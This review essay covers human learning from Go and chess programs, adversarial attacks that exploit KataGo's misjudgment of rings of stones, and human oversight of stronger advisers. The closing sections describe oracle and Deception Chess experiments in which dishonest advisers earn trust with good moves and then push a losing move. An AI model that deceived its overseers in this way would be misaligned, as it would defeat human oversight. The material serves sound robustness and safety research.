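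Centaur tournaments measure how well people play with a program's help. Evidence about how they play later on their own comes mainly from ordinary tournaments, where players cannot consult an engine. Understanding is harder to measure, and researchers usually infer it from how players handle positions they have not studied.

### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because most learning from programs seemed to happen there. In each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality of the professional's move is

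100% − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the professional's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the quality is 97%.

Move quality changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. In the study's statistical model, a typical move lost about 0.6 percentage points less than before. Over a player's 30 moves in the first 60, this adds up to roughly 18 percentage points per game. Opponents improved too, so the gain would not show up in professionals' results against each other.

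Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that led to a sequence absent from all earlier games in their database. This move should come later as the database grows, and it did until 2016, when it began to come earlier. These new moves also improved the most. They lost 0.61 points more than other moves before the strong programs arrived and only 0.09 more afterward.

Players might have achieved all this by memorising what programs play, so the researchers tested that explanation in several ways:

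- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice. The other 60% improved as well.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choices.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the change. If professionals had copied their new sequences from such games, fewer would now have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

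These tests make it unlikely that players simply copied long sequences, but players could still have memorised parts of games. Go players learn many sequences for a single corner, and a familiar corner can appear on an otherwise new board. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or the first choice of another program the player studied.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. AlphaGo's victory reached all professionals at once, so the data contain no comparable group that was unaffected by it. Other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed, though any such explanation would have to account for a sudden rise after 66 nearly flat years. KataGo may also slightly overrate moves in the style of the programs the players studied, because it learned in much the same way. Shin and colleagues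 leave open whether playing new moves caused the better play or merely accompanied it.

South Korea's compulsory military service provides a partial comparison. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, and some professionals had no access to Go programs during that time. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), a study of 1.3 million moves, found that play improved among professionals with access but not among those without. The improvement came once players could see a program's reasoning as well as its moves. This is better evidence that the programs mattered, but soldiers probably also had fewer human training partners and tournaments, which could have held them back.

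Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 professional moves and found a similar improvement, which was mostly early in the game. Players chose the program's preferred move more often and made fewer and smaller errors, and young players improved more than older ones.

Human players can come to agree more with a program without copying it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of Go games, in which human moves increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. The increase became steep in 2017, when such a program became publicly available. But the earlier increase cannot have come from programs, so people were already finding some of these moves on their own.

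### How professionals handle complex positions

Programs may also have changed which positions professionals are willing to play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of "strategic tension", which is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on each other.

They start with KataGo's prediction of who will own each point at the end. They then add a stone at a random empty point, record how the prediction changes in each part of the board, and repeat this many times. The link between two parts has the strength

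closeness × |average of Δ₁ × Δ₂| × weight

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in predicted ownership in the two parts, and the weight depends on how vulnerable the stones are and how much territory is at stake. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many parts are strongly linked at once. If two groups of stones have a link of 0.5 and nothing else is linked, the tension is 0.5. If three groups all have links of 0.5 with each other, it is 1.0.

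In professional Go games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise in about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its old level. Professionals now play with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, a Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Better play in general does not explain the rise, because stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than weaker ones.

AlphaGo cannot explain the whole rise either, since the rise began eight years before AlphaGo appeared. Cerioli and colleagues note that the first programs to use a modern form of search, such as Crazy Stone, appeared shortly before 2008. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The exact starting date of the rise is uncertain because each four-year period contains only about 150 games.

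The paper's title overstates its evidence. Professionals accept complicated positions more often, but their error rate in balanced positions still climbs steadily into the late middlegame, while the error rate of programs in computer tournaments stays low. Cerioli and colleagues themselves conclude that this complexity is still harder for people to handle than for engines.

### What chess players learned from computers

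Chess computers reached different countries at different times, which makes cause and effect easier to study. Shops in Western Europe began selling them in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had to wait until about 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this difference in *Training with AI* to study over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. An earlier version of the paper covered 1.6 million games from 1970 to 2000.

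The method compares changes in the two groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Western players gained 30 rating points after 1977 while similar Soviet players gained 10. The estimated benefit would be 20 points, because anything that helped both groups equally cancels out. Gaessler and Piezunka found that Western players improved after 1977 and that Soviet players began to catch up after 1989.

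Much else changed for Soviet players around 1989, so the second comparison is less convincing on its own. But two patterns suggest that computers were responsible for the improvement, since political change is unlikely to have produced either one. Players improved more with White than with Black, and early machines were more useful opponents for someone playing White. Also, only players who were weaker than the machines available at the time benefited.

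The computers seem to have helped mainly by replacing human training partners. Players with few chess events nearby benefited more, and players with access to a computer entered fewer tournaments. But players with access became worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. A computer does not get tired or lose concentration, so people who train with one see fewer of the careless mistakes that often decide games between humans.

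Better engines have not kept producing sudden improvements among the best players. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, following each year's top 20 players overall, top 20 under 20 and top 20 over 65. The best players improved gradually. The juniors improved suddenly in about 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. Neural network engines, which arrived in the late 2010s, brought no visible gain for the best players.

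The accuracy of the top 20 closely followed the rating of the best available engine, with a correlation of 0.75. But both rose over the period, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The contrast with Go probably has to do with how much was left to learn. By the mid-2000s, chess engines were clearly better than the best human players, so even stronger engines added little. In Go, programs went from well below professional level to far above it within a few years. The studies also measured different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves, where new opening ideas would help most, whereas the Go studies concentrated on the opening.

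A player can also adopt a program's style without becoming more accurate. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him a very different player, and he went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020. Yet compared with Stockfish's moves, his moves in 2018 and 2019 were slightly less accurate than in his best years, around 2012–13. His new style may have been harder to play against, which this comparison would not measure.

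### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Players usually learn from an engine by using it to analyze positions they have chosen, so they may miss ideas they would not think to look for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find such ideas inside the chess version of AlphaZero and teach them to people.

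For every position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. In practice, this is a list of weights, v. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives the position's score for the concept. They searched for concepts in four steps:

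1. **Choose positions.** They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had probably learned the ideas behind such moves late in training.
2. **Find a direction.** AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a v with few non-zero weights that gives the chosen line the higher score at every step:

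   v · z(chosen) > v · z(rejected)

   where z stands for the activations. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is the other way round.
3. **Check that the concept is teachable.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
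4. **Check that the concept is new.** They tested whether v could be rebuilt more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

To see how the second step works, suppose there are only two activations. If they are (0.8, 0.3) in the chosen line and (0.2, 0.5) in the rejected one, the weights (1, 0) separate the lines, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The real layers have thousands of activations, so many directions will separate any one pair of lines, and most are meaningless. The later steps are meant to remove these. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both checks.

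"New" here means only that the AlphaZero network's representations of a sample of human games do not capture the direction well, so some player may still have had the idea.

The researchers then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

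| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The article gives the last change as 6%, but the fractions come to about 9 percentage points. Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards.

This improvement is unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the article suggests. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but results with that pattern imply one of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The fourth player's change alone is almost no evidence of improvement.

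The larger problem is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters might have improved because they had learned the concepts, or because seeing a dozen strange solutions led them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test. They made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and it learned much more from positions that shared a concept. The experiment with people therefore supports only the conclusion that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in similar positions after brief study. It does not show that they kept the skill or won more games with it.

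One puzzle shows why these ideas are hard to find. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left a weakness that allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. One explained how a quiet queen move stopped a knight and prepared a later pawn advance, which the player called "not natural". But a player can understand each plan without knowing what the plans have in common. Schut and colleagues had trouble describing the shared concepts, and their method produces examples instead of explanations.

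### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, who played KataGo in July 2026, has probably learned as much from programs as any Go player. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with them and plays their suggested move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. In training, however, he had never beaten a program with a two-stone handicap, only with three stones.

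He received a two-stone handicap in the match, and the time limits also favoured him. KataGo ran on four graphics cards and could not calculate during his turns, so it may have been weaker than the programs he trained with.

Shin lost the first game. He said that a surprise on the third move had made all his preparation useless and that he had even felt like asking to start again. He had planned to keep a lead of about 13 points into the middlegame, which he thought would get him to the endgame safely. He made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead gradually shrank. A slight error on move 90 then forced him to try to capture White's stones in the centre. He failed and had to resign.

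He won the second game. Before the third, he said he would avoid fights and secure territory (观察者网, 2026, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*). KataGo changed its opening again, but this time he answered with a solid corner move and the game developed quietly. On move 80 he attacked and used the attack to build a large territory from the top of the board to the centre. He then played safely, repeatedly counting the score, and won the match 2–1.

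He had tried to avoid fights in the first game too, but had to attack to save himself. In the third game he attacked when it suited him. Preparation also seems to have helped in a way he had not expected. It did not let him predict KataGo's opening moves, but by the third game he had a plan that did not depend on them.

Shin needed a large head start and generous time limits to win two of the three games, so the match does not show that he is as strong as KataGo. He started the third game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. That 99% is the chance that a player as strong as KataGo would have from his position. If it had been Shin's real chance in every game, he would have lost at least one of three only about 3% of the time. In an even game, he would have had no lead and little prospect of gaining one.

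The match also provides little evidence of how much he had learned from programs, because there is no similar match from before he began training with them. It does show that a top player can sometimes protect a two-stone lead against KataGo without help, which many observers had not expected.

### Evaluations that are hard to use

Chess players have the same problem when an engine's evaluation depends on a line they would never find. Barthelemy measures the difficulty of a line by its entropy,

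S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)

where each p is the player's chance of finding the best move at one of the next eight turns, counting both sides. If the player has an even chance every time, the whole line has a probability of 1 in 256 and S is 8. If half the moves are obvious and the other half are even chances, S is 4. Barthelemy treats lines above 4 as too complex for most people to keep in mind.

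He applied this to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, using assumed values for how well different players can tell moves apart. For beginners, average entropy stayed between 6 and 7, so they would have had roughly a 1% chance of finding the whole line. For experts, it began near 4 and then fell. About 64% of the positions were within a pawn of equality, and experts faced lines with entropy above 4 most often in these positions.

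No beginners or experts took part, so these are predictions from a model, and they ignore that missing the best move often does little harm. Barthelemy's suggestion that engines show a line's difficulty as well as its strength would still help, particularly when only one move keeps the advantage.

Memorised openings can create this problem by taking players into positions they find hard to play. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 engine games, using a measure similar to the one in the Go study. Grandmasters followed known openings for up to about 20 moves, often reaching positions with more tension than those in engine games. Once they had to think for themselves, they simplified the position much faster than the engines did. This may be sensible for players who cannot calculate like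 an engine, but it could also give up the advantage that made the opening attractive.

### More uniform play

Players who learn from similar programs may also come to play more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The dual edges of AI*, using standard corner patterns from professional Go games played from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. Before strong programs became publicly available in 2017, the four most common patterns accounted for 8–13% of those played. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never used reached 18.7%.

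A second measure is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. If ten patterns are equally common, the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. In professional Go, the sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

This is consistent with Shin and colleagues' finding that new moves came earlier in the game. They counted a sequence as new if the whole board had not developed that way before, so a new combination of four familiar corner patterns could qualify. Professionals can therefore play more new games while using fewer different patterns in each corner.

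The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players are better at working out how to continue from a program's moves, which come without explanations. The strongest players may also have more time to prepare, or face opponents more likely to punish an inferior pattern.

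Professionals also spent less time on these patterns and more on later parts of the game, where preparation is less useful. This is a reasonable use of limited time, and by the program's estimate the new patterns are better balanced than the old ones. The loss of variety matters more if the program is wrong. People have learned to beat KataGo by exploiting its blind spots, and if most professionals take their openings from similar programs, they may repeat the same mistake without meeting an opponent who plays differently enough to expose it.

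## Finding mistakes in a program that outplays people

KataGo's best-known flaw is that it can badly misjudge whether a group of stones is in danger when the group forms a ring. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it, and beginners at Go soon learn to watch for this. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before researchers published the flaw.

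### A weak program that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the flaw by training a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo without search, then moved on to harder ones as it began to win.

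The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker sets up a small group that looks doomed, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

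| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, with more than about 128 visits per move, this version of KataGo was stronger than any human. More visits help, but 10 million take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had missed its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

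The attacker itself is a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the same plan without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine also won after giving it nine handicap stones, and a professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the plan to beat several other Go programs.

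### Average strength and worst-case reliability

An Elo rating describes a player's average strength against the opponents it happens to meet. Worst-case reliability is how well the player does against its most dangerous opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program scores 0.99 against ordinary opponents and 0.03 against anyone who knows a certain trick. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, the program's average score is 0.989 and its rating hardly changes, but the average falls to 0.03 if every opponent learns it.

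A single rating cannot describe results like KataGo's. A 97% win rate against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 Elo points above it, yet novices can beat the attacker and KataGo beats professionals.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of games against the original attacker even without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

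Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
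| A different type of network | – | 78% |

In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, but the final attacker won by making a smaller group inside the ring, a change that would hardly matter to a human defender. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder.

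The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the flaw. Each layer of such a network passes information only between neighbouring points. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* compared this to a game of telephone and suggested that it makes large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top professionals but still misjudged rings, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to punish this mistake.

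A comment on *Beyond the Board* adds that rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo probably has many related flaws, of which any one attacker finds only one or two. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Repairing a known flaw therefore takes much less computing power than finding the flaws that remain.

The latest network in these tests is from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the versions people used in 2025 and 2026. By August 2026, KaTrain, a program for studying Go, was supplying KataGo 1.18.1. KataGo has added experimental support for training transformers, but the results above suggest that changing the network type would not by itself remove the flaw. Shin Jin-seo won two handicap games in July 2026 by protecting his lead, so those wins don't show whether the flaw remains.

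### Fortresses in chess

Chess engines have a different weakness involving fortresses, positions in which the side with fewer or weaker pieces arranges them so that the opponent cannot break through. For example, a king and bishop might stand behind a wall of blocked pawns and guard every square where an enemy piece could enter. Even an extra queen would then have nothing to attack. If each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, the game can end in a draw.

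Search usually corrects a poor evaluation by looking ahead until something changes. In a fortress nothing changes, and the stronger side still has its extra pieces at the end of every line. To reach the 50-move limit, an engine has to look 100 single moves ahead. With only three sensible moves at each turn, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, although engines avoid many of them by recognising repeated positions. A person can instead ask whether the stronger side has any way to break through.

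The Spectator describes an April 2025 game in which Stockfish, playing White against Leela, evaluated its position as an almost certain win. But Leela gave up its queen and set up a fortress that White's queen and rooks could not enter. The wrong evaluation mattered because Stockfish had allowed this defence.

A chess engine can misjudge a position and still play the right moves. Roger Penrose composed a locked position in which Black has far more material but White can draw by moving back and forth. According to a chess column in Business Standard, engines rate White as lost but still find the moves that draw. A person who notices the misjudgment in such a position has found an error but cannot improve the engine's play.

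### Teams of varied AlphaZero players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, asked whether a team of programs that play differently from each other would have fewer blind spots. They trained one AlphaZero network to act as ten players, with an extra input selecting the player. Nine players received rewards for winning and for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The tenth was rewarded only for winning.

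For each puzzle, all ten players searched separately. The researchers then used a rule to pick the least optimistic of the players whose evaluations were close to the highest. They also counted how often at least one player was right, which is the score the team would get if it always picked a player that was right. The table compares the results on 53 fortresses and Penrose-style positions, which mainly test evaluation, with those on about 200 difficult puzzles from a computer chess forum.

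| Program | Fortress and Penrose positions | Forum puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlphaZero | 45% | 66% |
| The team's player trained only to win | 50% | 68% |
| Team, using the selection rule | 50% | 78% |
| Team, if any player is right | 55% | 84% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% | 88% |
| Crystal, a version of Stockfish with fortress detection | 58% | 88% |

Variety helped with the forum puzzles, but the selection rule did not improve results on the fortress set. As with the simulated chess manager, sometimes a player on the team found the right answer but the rule failed to identify that player. In games between the programs, the team was about 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero when the researchers chose a player for each opening based on other games.

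AlphaZero can learn these positions if it practises them. In a test with less training, an ordinary AlphaZero solved 4% of the fortress set. It solved 96% after starting many of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions. When the researchers held back random positions from training, it solved 88% of those. When they held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only 12%. As with KataGo's rings, practice helped much more with similar positions than with new ones.

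According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but difficult positions can still mislead engines. In March 2026, a contributor to the forum discussion *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* tested a composed position that White can draw. Leela found the right first move at once but did not evaluate the position as a draw until White's tenth move. A development version of Stockfish did so at White's eighth. This was one hobbyist's test of one position, but it again shows that an engine can find a good move without evaluating the position correctly.

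### Whether rare flaws matter

The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an engine can easily beat any human and still miss things that beginners see. It also explains that Stockfish's developers have not prioritized fortresses because they test changes in self-play, where fortresses are uncommon, and detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

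This is a good argument about average strength. A development version of Stockfish won the engine championship that ran from January to April 2026, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. For ordinary games, a weaker engine that understands fortresses would be a worse choice.

But the argument fails when an opponent can bring about the rare position on purpose. KataGo almost never loses to ordinary opponents because of rings, yet the attacker produced them in game after game. The opponent doesn't always need a copy of the program, since Pelrine learned the plan from one version of KataGo and used it against others.

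The chess evidence is weaker. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat the engine Rybka by closing the position and offering sacrifices until it overreached while playing for a win. Zahavy and colleagues note that such successes have become rarer as engines have improved. A fortress also normally only saves a draw, so an opponent gains less from it than from the rings of stones that KataGo misjudges.

### Reviewing many games and watching one

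A person could have prevented nearly all of KataGo's losses to these attackers. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get much better results by taking over some of its decisions. KataGo is not human-robust, because even an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring in time.

The definition assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. Tseng and colleagues point out that without that help, the person would have to anticipate the program's failures or play better than it everywhere. Someone watching a live game gets little warning from KataGo's evaluation, which stays near 99%. They also see many other moves that look wrong but turn out to be good.

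A reviewer has more to work with than a player in a live game, who has one position, limited time and no result to work back from. Wang and colleagues had thousands of finished games and an attacker that would have taken a single graphics processor about six years to train. They could take a game KataGo had lost, go back to the last position it could have won, and test how much search it needed to find the right move.

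Once a reviewer has described a flaw, players can watch for it. Someone partnered with KataGo could check for danger whenever its stones form a ring. Overriding its move is much more likely to be worthwhile in those positions than usual.

Some flaws are harder to exploit than the original ring attack. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one of the later ring attacks against KataGo at 512 visits, but only three to copy another at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not involve rings, which a player who had learned to watch only for rings would miss. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. Their attacker won 91% of games with it at 512 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo used almost no search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

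## Judging a stronger player's advice and keeping the final say

Someone who knows about KataGo's blind spot can watch for rings of stones, but an overseer usually has no such sign that the engine may be wrong. When the engine proposes a move the overseer would not have played, the overseer has to decide whether it is right without being able to work out the answer alone.

Checking a move can be easier than finding it, but only if its consequences come soon. A person can verify a short checkmate but has to take most of a slow plan on trust. Suppose the opponent has three sensible replies at each turn and the engine supplies its answer to every one. A person then has to follow 9 lines if the opponent moves twice before the plan succeeds, and 59,049 if the opponent moves ten times.

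Strong players also disagree with correct moves fairly often. Epoch AI gave five players, most with US ratings between 1700 and 2400, 20 difficult puzzles each to solve without an engine. The two best found the right move in 75% of them. If they had been checking an engine's solutions, they would have at first preferred a worse move in a quarter of the puzzles.

### Four powers of an overseer

"The final say" can refer to several powers, which require different knowledge.

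| Power | What the person needs to know | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among options | Which option is best for the team | Enough to compare them at every decision |
| Vetoing a proposal | That the proposal is worse than whatever will replace it | Enough to check it before it takes effect |
| Interrupting | That something is going wrong while it can still be put right | Constant attention and a quick reaction |
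| Setting the goal | What they want, and whether the program is pursuing it | Mostly before play, with checks afterwards |

Vetoing a move takes less knowledge than choosing one freely if the fallback is good. A chess player who rejects an engine's first choice and automatically gets its second will often lose very little, but may lose the game if they have to find a replacement alone. Interrupting the AI is harder because nobody asks the person for a decision, so they have to notice the problem themselves.

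Setting the goal takes the least playing skill. A beginner can tell an engine to aim for a draw but may struggle to judge whether a particular move serves that aim. But designers may choose the goal themselves, as the researchers did in Honor of Kings.

### An adviser that may want the player to lose

Unlike the engines discussed so far, which were meant to help, the adviser in the test proposed by Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) might be meant to make the player lose. Their paper, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, is about "oracles", AI systems that can affect the world only by sending messages. They wanted people to practise with chess oracles before having to deal with far more capable ones.

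At the start of a game, the player is randomly assigned an honest or a dishonest adviser, either of which is much stronger than the player. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one they have. Dishonest advisers are common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player benefits from the advice only by telling good advice from bad.

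Miller and colleagues suggested starting with programs in every role, including the player's, because training takes millions of games. People could take over as players later. The opponent would train separately so that it could not exploit the adviser's presence. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed, so that the researchers could see whether the advice had any influence.

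The main result would be the probability of honesty below which a trained player ignores the adviser completely. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for handling a powerful AI than a threshold of 20%.

Advice can be worth following even when the adviser is probably lying. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which. Guessing wins 10% of the time, so following the adviser is better whenever the chance that they are honest is above 10%. A player in a hopeless chess position is in much the same situation. We can't learn anything about the player's judgement from such cases, so Miller and colleagues wanted to identify and exclude them.

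They used another game with doors to explain when an adviser can prove its honesty. One door hides a large prize, another a small one, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, one at a time, and gets advice before each. An honest adviser points to the large prize first. A dishonest adviser gains nothing by doing the same, because it could then withhold only the small prize. So a player who finds the large prize first can trust the second piece of advice.

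Now suppose there is also a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second. In this invented example, the large prize is worth 10 and the trap loses the player 100. A dishonest adviser will let the player win 10 to earn the trust it needs to make them lose 100, so good early advice no longer proves that the adviser is honest.

Chess is closer to the second game, since a dishonest adviser can gain enough trust with twenty good suggestions to get one losing move accepted. But the good moves may leave the player so far ahead that they win without further help. When the best move looks strange, a suspicious player may reject it even if the adviser is honest.

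### The Deception Chess games

Members of the forum LessWrong tried a version of this in late 2023, with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. Alex, who played at a level equivalent to a US rating of very roughly 800–900, faced a computer that Zane estimated at 1200–1300. Three advisers of about 1500–1600 strength discussed the moves with Alex in a group chat. Zane, one of the advisers, was honest, and the other two wanted Alex to lose. The game took about two and a half of the three hours allowed.

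Alex won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that the wrong adviser was the honest one. That adviser had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the adviser never got the opportunity.

On move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. The dishonest adviser invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. Engine analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later in the game, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but the others were too suspicious to follow the idea.

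Alex concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to work out who was lying. *Deception Chess* quotes Alex as saying that comparing suggestions was much easier than coming up with a move. This supports the idea that checking a move is easier than finding one, at least when the advisers are only moderately stronger.

In the second game, Max, who was new to chess, had one honest and two dishonest advisers, all rated about 1900. They again had three hours and used a little over two. With time running short, Max took a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Max lost the queen and the game. Afterwards, Max was sure, correctly, that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. Alex had won despite misjudging the advisers.

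Zane never organised a third game. The player's experience, the advisers' strength and the opponent all changed between the two games, so nobody can tell which change mattered. If players won 50% of games with one group of advisers and 30% with another, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 46 games with each group, or well over 200 hours of play at this pace.

Later that November, another forum member posted two chess positions, each with written arguments from an honest and a dishonest adviser. One reader, who estimated their rating at 1450, questioned both advisers at length about the second position. The reader became 75% confident in the dishonest adviser and chose its move, which turned an advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of about two. None of the reader's questions had addressed the opponent's reply that refuted the move. One person wrote both advisers'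 answers and only a few readers took part, but the example shows how questioning an adviser can make someone more confident without making them more accurate.

### Larger experiments on whom people believe

No one seems to have repeated the dishonest chess experiment with people on a larger scale, but other studies have tested parts of the problem with many more participants.

In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate 20 chess positions, choosing one of four answers for each. The players then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. The adviser was either an International Master rated 2335, who was right in 75% of the positions, or a casual player, who was right in 15%. Some participants knew whose answers they were seeing, and the rest knew only that the two advisers were equally likely.

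The master's advice raised accuracy from 41.8% to 50.8% among the stronger half of the players, and from 31.2% to 42.5% among the weaker half. Copying every answer would have given both groups 75%. Even players who knew the advice came from the master kept their own answer in about half of the cases where they disagreed with it.

Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they did not know who was advising them. The players would still have gained on average by copying all the advice, since the two advisers together were right 45% of the time. The advisers were people and gave no reasons, so players might treat an engine differently. But the result shows that players can be too reluctant to accept advice and still have no useful ability to spot bad advice.

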